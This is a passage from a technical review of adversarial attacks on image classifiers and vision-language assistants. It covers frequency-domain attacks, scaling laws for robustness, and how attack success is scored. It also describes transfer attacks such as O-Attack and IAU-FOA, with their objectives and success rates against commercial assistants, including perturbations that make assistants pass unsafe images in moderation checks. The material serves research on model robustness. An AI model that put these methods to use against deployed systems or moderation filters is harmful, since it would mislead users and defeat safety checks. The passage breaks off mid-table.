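Shao and colleagues tested the idea by computing a PGD perturbation, keeping only its low or high frequencies, and adding the result to the image. At ε = 0.01, the low-frequency part left ResNet50-32x4d with 59.0% accuracy and ViT-B/16 with 55.8%. The high-frequency part left the ResNet with 3.3% and the ViT with 33.4%. Fine patterns therefore reduced the convolutional network's accuracy much more than the transformer's.

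Adding convolutional layers in front of a transformer removed this advantage. Such a hybrid scored 84.0% without an attack, compared with 75.7% for ViT-B/16, but only 7.3% against the high-frequency part. Shao and colleagues suggest that the added layers learn fine patterns that help recognize ordinary photographs but are easy to corrupt. This might also explain Swin-S's low score in the table, since Swin-S computes attention within small windows, much as a convolution uses small neighbourhoods. Tang and colleagues also found that Swin models behaved more like convolutional networks than like other transformers.

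A filter only removes parts of an attack that someone designed without it, so these experiments do not reveal how well an attacker could do by aiming at low frequencies from the start. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built attacks for that purpose. The Fourier transform writes an image as M·e^(iφ), where the magnitude M gives the strength of each wave and the phase φ gives its position. An attacker can change either of them, or the pixels directly:

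x′ = F⁻¹{ M·δ_mag · e^(i(φ + δ_phase)) } + δ_pixel,

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. In the main experiments they used one of the three perturbations at a time. They searched for the one that minimized λ·‖x′ − x‖₂ − CE, where CE is the classifier's cross-entropy loss and λ sets how heavily distortion counts. They compared the attacks at equal image quality, because a pixel budget would not treat the three kinds of change alike.

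The pixel attack worked best against the two ResNets, while the phase attack worked best against the ViT models and Swin-B. At distortions large enough for the attacks to succeed often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets under the pixel attack, but more vulnerable under the phase and magnitude attacks. As expected, the phase attack on ResNet-50 concentrated on high frequencies, while the attacks on the other models concentrated on low ones. When Kim and colleagues restricted the phase attack to high frequencies, it became stronger against ResNet-50 and much weaker against ViT-B.

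Unlike the other transformers, DeiT-S was most vulnerable to the pixel attack. The tested version had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, a process called distillation. A version trained without distillation was most vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers. The frequencies at which a model is vulnerable therefore depend on its training as well as its architecture.

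Standard benchmarks such as AutoAttack limit changes to pixel values, and the perturbations they find tend to contain a lot of high-frequency detail. This gives transformers an advantage that disappears when the attacker uses another kind of change. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks three transformers above convolutional networks in general, based on how much each model relies on low frequencies, which it treats as robust. Kim and colleagues found that low frequencies are robust only against some attacks, so this ranking cannot predict how the models would perform against an attacker who can choose the kind of change.

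### Pretraining data and model size

CLIP's training set was hundreds of times larger than ImageNet, and many later encoders used billions of images. Shao and colleagues found no sign that more data protects a model unless the training includes attacks. ResNet50-swsl, pretrained on 940 million images, was 3.6 points more accurate than ResNet50-32x4d on unaltered photographs but 5.1 points less accurate at the smallest attack budget. A related network pretrained on 100 million images kept only 6.5% accuracy under attack.

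The most robust model in the AutoAttack test was trained without extra data, using sharpness-aware minimization. This method looks for weights that still give a low loss after they are changed slightly. It resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change applies to the weights instead of the image. It raised ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack from 39.8% to 59.8% at ε = 0.001, but not above 0.1% at ε = 0.01.

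Tang and colleagues tested pretraining more directly by adding it to fixed training recipes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of labelled photographs, raised ViT-B/16's score from 3.8% to 23.1% on ImageNet-A and from 29.9 to 50.2 on ImageNet-C. However, it lowered the worst-case scores of both transformers and convolutional networks under attack. Kim and colleagues found that a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K resisted attacks better than one trained on ImageNet alone when the typical pixel change exceeded about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale, but did worse against smaller changes. With enough distortion, the attacks succeeded on nearly every image for both models.

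A 2025 study seems at first to give a more hopeful answer. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change, and averaged it over six groups of tests. For a training set of D images, they fitted

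attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀ D.

According to their abstract, ten times more data cut attack success by 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size cut it by 13.4%. The formula shows that both figures are percentage points. For example, it predicts a success rate of 36.3% for 1.2 million images and 33.2% for 12 million, a fall of about 3 points but almost 9% in relative terms.

Most of the apparent benefit of data disappears when model size enters the equation. Developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets, and model size and dataset size had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together, with N for the number of parameters:

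attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀ D − 12.53 · log₁₀ N.

With model size held constant, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted attack success rate by only about two percentage points. The selection of images may matter more than their number. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. SigLIP encoders, which are related to CLIP and were trained on about 155 times as much data, came close to that rate but did not beat it. Most CLIP models were more vulnerable than predicted from the amount of training data, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to low-quality image-text pairs from the web.

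The word "adversarial" in the study's title is misleading, because most of the tests were not optimized attacks. One group changed colour, contrast or brightness at random. Two groups laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over the picture, one altered objects in it, and the other two were ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions. None used the model's gradients to find the worst change to a particular image, and Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based attacks to check whether the trends hold. The trends may not hold under such attacks. The DINOv2 family performed best in this study, but Pulfer and colleagues' encoder attack made even the largest DINOv2 model nearly useless for finding photographs of the same building.

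The study does apply to simple attacks, such as covering part of an object. In a test, six people still recognized more than 93% of the pictures under the heaviest pattern, while the best of five models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people recognized. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on such patterns came close to human accuracy. Its resistance carried over to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours, so an attacker could defeat this kind of training by changing the colours.

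Size has mixed effects in tests with optimized attacks. In Shao and colleagues' test, ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* found no correlation between parameter count and its measure of robustness. Tang and colleagues found that larger models were more robust in most families, but that EfficientNets became less robust as they grew. Larger EfficientNets also take larger images, and larger inputs reduced robustness in a separate test of automatically generated networks. This fits the counting argument for adversarial examples, since an attacker can add up more small changes when an image has more pixels.

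Size helps more consistently once training includes attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested three adversarially trained transformers from one family. Those with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters kept 43.1%, 47.0% and 49.6% accuracy at 4/255, so quadrupling the size added 6.5 percentage points. But the vision transformer from the 2023 project, with only 22.8 million parameters, did as well as the largest of the three.

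### Scaling up adversarial training

If larger networks make better use of adversarial training, a developer might hope to solve the problem with enough compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, estimated how fast robustness grows with compute by training 320 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the loss function and the length of training, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. They divided the range of training compute into 19 intervals, took the best AutoAttack result in each, and fitted

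robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × C^0.01,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02. A model with 60% robust accuracy would gain roughly 1.4 points. To reach 70%, its developer would need (70/60)^100 times the compute, which is about five million times as much. The exact multiple means little, because the exponent has only one significant digit. If the true value were 0.015, the multiple would be about 30,000, which is still out of reach for most developers.

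The fit explains about three quarters of the variation and covers only two orders of magnitude in compute. It also has no upper limit, so it would eventually predict accuracy above 100%. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce one published result with the same setup, they reached 59.9% instead of 63.6%. They took this as a sign that some leading methods are sensitive to small changes in the training setup, and advised choosing setups without this weakness before adding compute. Networks trained with synthetic data improved faster with scale than those trained without it, which suggested that data was limiting the others.

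Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed up on data. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on synthetic versions of CIFAR-10 with 5 to 100 million images. Seven settings of the image generators gave them data of different quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. Their main scaling law can be written as

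L = A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^p / D^β + E·(1 + FID)^q,

where L is the loss on a mix of attacked and unaltered test images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. The third remains however large N and D become, and only better data can reduce it. Even with perfect data, a loss of E is left.

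The law also shows how best to divide a given amount of compute between network size and dataset size. With good synthetic data, the two should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use a network about nine times larger and eleven times as many images. Previous record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for an earlier record holder that had 267 million parameters and used the same training compute. The largest run reached 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, a record at the time.

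According to the law, accuracy under attack levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. To see whether people do better, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong and showed them to three members of their own team. The three averaged 90.5% accuracy, assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, so most of the raters made the same mistake as the model.

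The plateau may therefore come partly from the benchmark. A change of 8/255 can alter the visible content of a picture only 32 pixels wide, and a model that still gives the original label is then arguably wrong. Without the 727 images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human figure to 96.5%, still a gap of 17 points. The human figure also does not measure people's robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network. Three raters from the research team are too few to establish the human limit, and the close agreement between human accuracy and the predicted plateau could be a coincidence.

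Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Their record model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the fitted curve by about nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes that training methods and architectures do not improve. The estimate is best read as evidence against relying on scale alone, though it is based on only one type of network and one dataset of tiny images.

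### The best results so far

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard leaderboard for these tests. It generally excludes defences that use randomness or internal optimization, or whose gradients carry no information, because such defences often defeat standard attacks without being more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues still rank first on its CIFAR-10 list, with 73.71%.

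The top ImageNet entry at 4/255 in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is a Swin-L transformer with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy without an attack. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. The Swin-L model uses MeanSparse, a method applied after training that suppresses some variation in the network's internal features. The model's score may be somewhat too high, because *VanillaBench* lists a CIFAR-10 model that uses the same method at 75.28%, whereas RobustBench's own table lists it at 73.10%. RobustBench is meant to record the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, so a stronger attack may account for the difference.

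An encoder without adversarial training scores about zero in this test, so 62% is a large improvement. But an attacker with the weights can still make the best listed model misclassify nearly two out of five photographs with changes that are hard to see. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each of the 30 ImageNet models with a conventionally trained network of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points. The 30 models averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack.

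The leaderboard provides little evidence about foundation models, because 29 of the 30 networks had no training data beyond ImageNet. The AdvXL project of 2024 applied adversarial training to classifiers at web scale, and Wang and colleagues did the same for CLIP. The evidence that large datasets don't protect models therefore concerns mainly ordinary pretraining, which doesn't include adversarial examples.

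## Scoring an attack when the model answers in free text

Robust accuracy requires a fixed list of labels and one right answer per image, but an assistant that describes pictures in its own words has no such list. Several answers may be right, such as "sofa" and "couch", and an answer can be partly wrong, as when a caption mentions both the true object and a false one. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In one case below, this choice changes the success rate on the same model from 13% to 95%.

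### Matching strings, captions and answers

The strictest test is whether the output contains text the attacker chose in advance. All 150 attempts by Schlarmann and colleagues on an undefended LLaVA passed this test at 2/255. It needs no judgement, and a long sentence will hardly ever appear by chance. But near misses count as failures, so the success rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 steps per image and found the attack much less successful with 500. The test also doesn't count attacks that make a model describe the wrong object in its own words.

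A looser test counts any change in the answer as a success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) applied both tests to the same outputs. They altered photographs at 16/255 to make four open assistants produce one of seven target phrases, and collected 6,615 pairs of answers to the original and altered versions. A text-comparison program found a change in 66.4% of the pairs. A judge model found anything related to the target phrase in only 0.756%, and the phrase itself in only two pairs. BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the pairs, never changed its answer, while the other three assistants changed theirs at least 99% of the time. Some of these changes were slight, since the judge rated only 46.6% of all pairs as substantially or completely different.

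CIDEr, the caption score in many of the white-box tests, counts shared phrases. For phrases of n words, it is

CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ)),

where c is the model's caption, s₁ to sₘ are the human captions, and gₙ lists how often each phrase occurs, with more weight on phrases that are rare in the whole collection. The final score averages the results for n = 1 to 4 and rescales them, so good captions can score above 100. CIDEr is useful for measuring damage, but it has no natural boundary between success and failure, and a correct caption in unusual words gets a low score. It also reveals little about what the model reported instead. A caption that names the attacker's chosen object and one that is nonsense can both score near zero.

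Question-answering benchmarks such as VQA v2 use soft accuracy. Ten people answer each question, and a model's answer earns min(k/3, 1) points if k of them gave it. If two people wrote "couch", that answer earns two thirds of a point. The rule allows for disagreement among people, but it works only for short answers that match one of theirs.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported both soft accuracy and exact match for six commercial assistants. Before the attack, the averages were 60.7% and 50.3%, a ten-point difference due only to the scoring rule. Under attack, soft accuracy fell to 16.1%. That figure would be misleading without the clean baseline, because the assistants had already missed 39% of the available points on unaltered images. Baselines also affect comparisons between models, as with LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. One assistant fell from 78.8%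 to 20.5% and another from 45.2% to 7.4%, so the first lost more points but a smaller share of its accuracy.

Keyword matching suits attacks that try to make a model describe a chosen target picture. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, had people label each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then checked which of these matched the attacked model's description. When GPT-4o was also the attacked model, 82% of attempts matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% at least half and 13% all of them. On the same model, a judge that scored overall similarity put the success rate at 95%.

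The loosest rule counts an attack as successful if the answer matches at least one of the three keywords, so some successes are accidental. An older attack in the same comparison scored 8% on GPT-4o under this rule at perturbation sizes of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, but only 1% or 2% when scored by the judge. Most of the keyword matches were probably accidental, because the rate did not change when the perturbation grew fourfold.

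The keyword threshold can change which attack looks stronger. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a newer version of M-Attack scored 99% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the loosest rule, compared with 97% for MPCAttack. When all keywords had to match, the newer M-Attack scored 45% and MPCAttack scored 51%.

### A language model as judge

Many recent tests on commercial assistants use a language model to score the outputs. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested their attack, IAU-FOA, with a common version of this protocol in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*.

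1. The victim describes the attacked image in no more than 25 words.
2. The victim describes the target image under the same instruction.
3. The judge, GPT-4o, reads the two descriptions and returns a similarity score from 0 to 1.
4. The attack succeeds if the score is at least 0.5.

The success rate at threshold τ is the share of the N image pairs whose score sᵢ is at least τ. Researchers usually also report the average score.

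The judge sees neither picture. It is instructed to reward agreement on the main subject, ignore fine details, and keep the score high if one description adds information without contradicting the other. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and scores of 0.3 to 0.5 mean only a shared theme. The original M-Attack test used a threshold of 0.3, so descriptions that shared only a theme with the target could pass. Nie and colleagues gave the judge the same instructions as Jia and colleagues but required a score above 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 therefore counts as a success for Jia and colleagues but a failure for Nie and colleagues, which matters if the judge often returns round numbers.

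IAU-FOA succeeded on 75.0% of pairs across six commercial models, with an average similarity of 0.60. The failures must have scored between 0 and 0.5, so the successes averaged between 0.63 and 0.80. On the judge's scale, a typical success names the right subject but gets some details wrong. Nie and colleagues varied the success threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on 19 models. Their attack beat an older one over most of that range, but on many models both attacks' success rates approached zero at the strictest thresholds.

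### Losing the true object or reporting a false one

The protocol compares the attacked description only with the target, so it does not check whether the victim still reports what the picture actually shows. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to make assistants describe sheep in a field. One assistant described three sheep in the back of a red truck with a boat loaded on top. Another reported a "surreal edited image" of sheep inside a speedboat. The judge's instructions allow extra information, so both answers could count as successes. But a reader would still learn from either answer that the picture contained a boat, and from the second that it had been edited.

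The protocol can also record a successful attack as a failure. This happens when the attacker only wants to hide an object, such as a real vehicle, and the victim reports neither that object nor the chosen false one. An attacker who wants a decoy recognized as a vehicle does need the false report. CIDEr and question-answering accuracy mainly measure loss of the true content, whereas keywords and judges mainly measure whether the false content appears. A test could record both with two yes-or-no questions per image.

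Some tasks avoid the problem by limiting the possible answers, so ordinary accuracy can be used. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues asked assistants whether an image contained a particular kind of unsafe content, which left only two possible answers. They counted an attack as successful when an assistant judged an unsafe image safe.

### The same attack at 75.0% and 85.5%

Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on the same six commercial models, using 1,000 image pairs in their main comparison and 100 in their tests of defences and design choices. They also ran two competing attacks at both sample sizes. The table shows average success rates without any defence.

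| Attack | 1,000 pairs (%) | 100 pairs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAU-FOA | 75.0 | 85.5 | 10.5 |
| MPCAttack | 58.9 | 69.0 | 10.1 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 53.7 | 63.8 | 10.1 |

For one model, a rate of 85.5% on 100 pairs has a standard error of √(0.855 × 0.145/100), or about 3.5 points. Averaging over six models lowers this only if the models fail on different pairs, so 3.5 points is a cautious figure for the average too. If the true rate is 75%, the standard error is about 4.3 points. The gap for IAU-FOA is therefore between 2.4 and 3 standard errors, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

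Tuning could explain part of the gap. Jia and colleagues chose several settings of IAU-FOA by its success on 100 pairs, which would favour it on those pairs. But the competing attacks mostly used the settings from their original papers and still gained about ten points. The 100 pairs may also have been easier, or the judge or the commercial models may have changed between the tests. If all three attacks were tested on the same 100 pairs, their similar gains are not independent evidence.

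IAU-FOA led MPCAttack by almost the same margin in both tests, 16.1 and 16.5 points, so comparisons within one set of pairs seem more reliable than the rates themselves. Comparing rates across the two sets can reverse a conclusion. After JPEG compression, IAU-FOA succeeded on 80.3% of the 100 pairs, down 5.2 points from 85.5% on the same pairs without compression. Compared with the 75.0% on the 1,000 pairs, the same result would make compression appear to help the attacker.

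Other papers may have the same problem. In Nie and colleagues' comparison of perturbation budgets, every success rate at 8/255 and 12/255 is a whole percentage, as it would be with 100 images per model. The rates at 16/255 include decimals and match those of the main test, which used 1,000 images. If the tests at smaller budgets used an easier subset, the comparison understates how much a larger budget helps the attack.

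### Errors by the judge

A judge distorts the success rate through two kinds of error. If p is the true rate, t the share of real successes it recognizes and f the share of failures it wrongly accepts, the measured rate is

r = t·p + f·(1 − p).

A judge can agree closely with people and still misestimate the success rate. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), three people and a GPT-4o-mini judge rated 50 responses to harmful requests. The judge agreed with the human majority on 92% of them, about as often as the people agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. Yet the success rate was 72% according to the judge, eight points below the 80% according to the people. These figures imply that the judge missed four of the 40 successes and counted no failures as successes, so its measured rate was r = 0.9 × 0.8 =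 0.72.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the choice of judge. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) compared four judge models with a human annotator on whether an assistant had completed a task. Agreement with the human ranged from 62% for GPT-4.1 mini to 97% for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 mini often counted refusals as completed tasks, which would inflate the success rate of an attack on safety rules.

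Judges seem to do better on questions with clear answers than on graded scores. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a judge and a human check agreed on 99.0% of 300 answers, and the judge accepted no wrong answer as correct. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) compared judges' graded ratings of 20 text completions with the average of two people's ratings. Exact agreement ranged from 35% to 70%, depending on the quality rated and the type of completion, though the ratings were within one point of each other much more often. Such small differences matter most when many scores lie close to a success threshold.

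None of these studies tested the caption-similarity score itself, so its error rate against human readers is uncertain. False successes on unrelated pictures are probably rare, because a weak attack in Jia and colleagues' comparison had an average success rate of only 0.1% on the six commercial models. Borderline captions are a greater concern. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) rescored captions from five victim models with two other judges. The same attack ranked first each time, but the success rates varied.

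Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models may make the same mistakes. Liu and Lao checked their judge against what they call a "human labeller", which was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its kappa with their judge was 0.77 on whether the attack delivered its target. False positives also matter more when successes are rare. At a measured rate of 0.756%, if a judge wrongly accepted one failure in 200, those errors would account for most of the reported successes. Independence is also a problem in the newer M-Attack test, where the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was one of the models attacked.

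### Prompts and repeated attempts

A success rate also depends on what the user asks. With a 25-word limit, a caption may omit an object that the assistant would have reported if asked directly. The prompt's effect also depends on the pictures. The few successful deliveries in Liu and Lao's test were concentrated on screenshots and documents, where a model is already likely to copy out text. An average over many photographs would understate the risk to a system that reads mainly documents.

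Assistants can give different answers to the same image and question, so researchers must also decide how to count repeated attempts. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) sampled five responses and counted a success if any of them complied with the harmful request. Three judges voted on each response, with ties cautiously given the lowest rating. The any-of-five rule is generous, however. If each response succeeds independently with probability 0.2, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, while the chance that most of the five succeed is 6%. The rule is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, but it would overstate the danger to a system that combines several answers before acting.

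### What a sound report should state

A sound report should give results on unaltered images under the same scoring rule, and state separately how often the model stopped reporting the true object and how often it reported the false one the attacker chose. For targeted attacks, it should also score the unaltered source images against their targets, to show how many pairs would pass without an attack. It should give the exact prompt, the versions of the attacked model and the judge, the judge's instructions, the threshold and the rule for counting repeated responses. Every rate should come with the number of image pairs, how the researchers selected them, and an error estimate that accounts for testing several models on the same images. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, especially near the threshold, and the report should say whether the judge tended to overcount or undercount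 successful attacks.

Publishing the raw responses would let others apply a different threshold or judge. Nie and colleagues note that updates to a commercial service can change its outputs, so model names and a fixed prompt are not enough to repeat a test. Liu and Lao released their answer pairs and every judge response, so anyone can recompute their figures without querying the judge again.

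## Attacks built on public models and tried on commercial assistants

Companies keep the weights of their commercial assistants secret, so outsiders have to rely on transfer attacks, which are computed on public encoders called surrogates. Such attacks work poorly with a single ordinary surrogate. Images that Mei and colleagues altered to fool one CLIP model barely affected Qwen-VL. Newer attacks combine several surrogates and try to make the model give a wrong description chosen by the attacker. The latest two, O-Attack (September 2026) and IAU-FOA (October 2026), succeeded on commercial assistants in about three quarters of attempts.

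### Aiming at a target picture

The attacker chooses a source photograph x, which people will still see, and a target picture t, whose content the assistant should report. With public encoders f₁ to f_M, the attacker looks for

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σₘ [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t))].

Unlike the encoder attack of Pulfer and colleagues, which pushed an embedding away from its original value in any direction, this attack pulls the embedding toward that of the target picture. It doesn't need a language model or knowledge of the user's question, because it changes what the picture seems to show.

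The sum over encoders helps the attack transfer. A perturbation that exploits a weakness specific to one encoder lowers only that encoder's term. To lower all the terms, the perturbation has to contain features that all the encoders associate with the target, and an encoder outside the set is then more likely to respond to those features too. In tests by Nie and colleagues on six commercial models, O-Attack succeeded 60.0% of the time with one surrogate and 81.4% with three. Adding a fourth surrogate, another version of CLIP, raised the success rate only to 82.2%.

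Most of the tests below use 1,000 photographs from a 2017 attack competition as sources, 1,000 COCO photographs as targets, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 attack steps. A language model scores the assistant's descriptions, usually with a success threshold of about 0.5.

### From M-Attack to O-Attack and IAU-FOA

M-Attack (2025) compares random crops of the two pictures instead of the whole pictures. A perturbation that works only as one fixed arrangement of pixels fails on most crops, so the attack has to put recognizable target content in many parts of the image. In Nie and colleagues' test on ten commercial models, M-Attack succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 2.1% for AnyAttack, which uses a trained network to generate perturbations.

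M-Attack matches only the summary embedding of each crop. Assistants such as LLaVA read the patch features instead, and a single summary leaves out much of the local detail that they contain. FOA-Attack (2025) therefore matches patch features as well. It groups the patches of each picture into K clusters, with centres aᵢ for the attacked image and bⱼ for the target, and looks for the cheapest way to pair them:

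min over P ≥ 0 of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)), with every row and column of P adding up to 1/K.

This is an optimal transport problem, in which Pᵢⱼ is the share of cluster i that goes to cluster j. The attack then makes the paired clusters more alike. A region can match similar content anywhere in the target, so the two pictures don't need the same layout.

Two attacks from 2026 improved other parts of the method. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops at each step, which makes the search steadier. MPCAttack adds surrogate models trained differently from CLIP, including DINOv2.

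IAU-FOA extends FOA-Attack. FOA-Attack's constraint on rows and columns forces every cluster to be matched, even if the attacked image has a large area of sky and the target has nothing like it. Jia and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that is weaker for clusters of the attacked image that have no good match. The attack also brightens, darkens and recolours the image at every step, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel values. This should help against commercial assistants, because the attacker does not know how they process images.

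Jia and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributed, using the same 100 image pairs and six commercial models. The full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour and 69.2% without patch matching. Restoring the strict constraint lowered success by only 4.3 points. Success rose from 69.5% with 100 search steps to 85.5% with 300, but was slightly lower with 400 and 500. One likely reason is that a longer search adapts the perturbation more closely to the surrogates.

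O-Attack starts from a measurement of how similar different encoders are. Nie and colleagues compared layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold the features of the same n images in two layers, after subtracting the average from each column, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 when the two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. On 1,000 captioned COCO photographs, the strongest similarity between CLIP's image encoder and those of two open assistants did not occur at the final layers. O-Attack therefore matches the target in several late layers at once.

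The attack also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the search, which produces many slightly different encoders. It uses captions to pull the image toward the target's description and away from the source's. Its objective rewards a high average match over all encoders and crops but penalizes variance, so that the attack doesn't rely on a few surrogates that are easy to fool.

In a version without the random switching, adding the late image layers raised success on six models from 60.7% to 71.2%, and on GPT-5.4 from 41% to 59%. Inner layers also helped in PRAF-Attack, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) present in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Their attack chooses inner layers whose gradients agree with those of the final layer, and removing this step lowered success on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. Nie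 and colleagues suspect that attacking only the final layer fits the surrogates too closely, while Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that it misses local features in the inner layers that often transfer better.

The table gives average success rates in per cent from the two main tests. All models in it are commercial.

| Attack | Nie and colleagues, ten models | Jia and colleagues, six models |
|---|---|---|
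| M-Attack | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| FOA-Attack | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5 | 53.7 |
| MPCAttack | 64.6 | 58.9 |
| IAU-FOA | – | 75.0 |
| O-Attack | 77.1 | – |

Within each test, success roughly doubled from M-Attack to the newest method at the same perturbation budget. But O-Attack and IAU-FOA can't be ranked from the table, because the results of the two tests differ by more than the gap between these new attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, MPCAttack scored 76.7% in Nie and colleagues' test and 62.1% in the other. Comparing the new attacks by their leads over MPCAttack doesn't settle the ranking either, since O-Attack had the larger lead on GPT-5.4 (33.7 points to 28.2) and IAU-FOA had the larger lead on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (12.3 points to 4.9).

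### What O-Attack does to commercial models

O-Attack's success rate on the ten models ranged from 62.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for xAI's Grok. Some of the ten were smaller versions, such as Gemini Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet rather than Opus. The larger versions may be no safer, since IAU-FOA succeeded more often on Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%) than on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.4%). In a second group of 14 widely used models, O-Attack averaged 81.7%, with the lowest rate, 49.2%, on ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

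O-Attack succeeds much more often with a larger perturbation budget. On six of the commercial models, its success rate was 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. Nie and colleagues probably used fewer images for the two smaller budgets, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The effect varies by model. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced success from 77.2% to 52% on GPT-5.4, but from 79.7% to 25% on Kimi K2.5.

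The altered images also reduce the models' accuracy on questions that the attacker did not know in advance. On 300 images from VQA v2, O-Attack cut the six models' average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. The much weaker M-Attack still cut it to 29.3%, although it produced the target description in only 39.7% of attempts on these models. The success rates in the table therefore probably understate the threat from someone who only wants to hide an object.

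Nie and colleagues also tested content moderation, where the attacker has an obvious motive and controls the exact pixels uploaded. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The assistants often justified the wrong verdict with a harmless description, such as people walking near a wall.

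More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested another attack, VISTA, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack succeeded 64% of the time in normal mode and 60% with extended thinking, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 image pairs in each mode. Reasoning probably helps little because it starts from features that already describe the wrong scene. It could help if the model detected signs of tampering, as Seed 2.0 did when it labeled one attacked picture a "distorted, glitched image", but even then Seed 2.0 went on to describe the boats in the target image.

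### Are newer models harder to fool?

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models with the 1,000 pairs they had used for the earlier six. IAU-FOA's success rate averaged 66.7%, compared with 75.0% on the earlier group. Three of the five new models were versions of GPT-5.6, so the lower average partly reflects the choice of models. The table gives each model's success rate in per cent.

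| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
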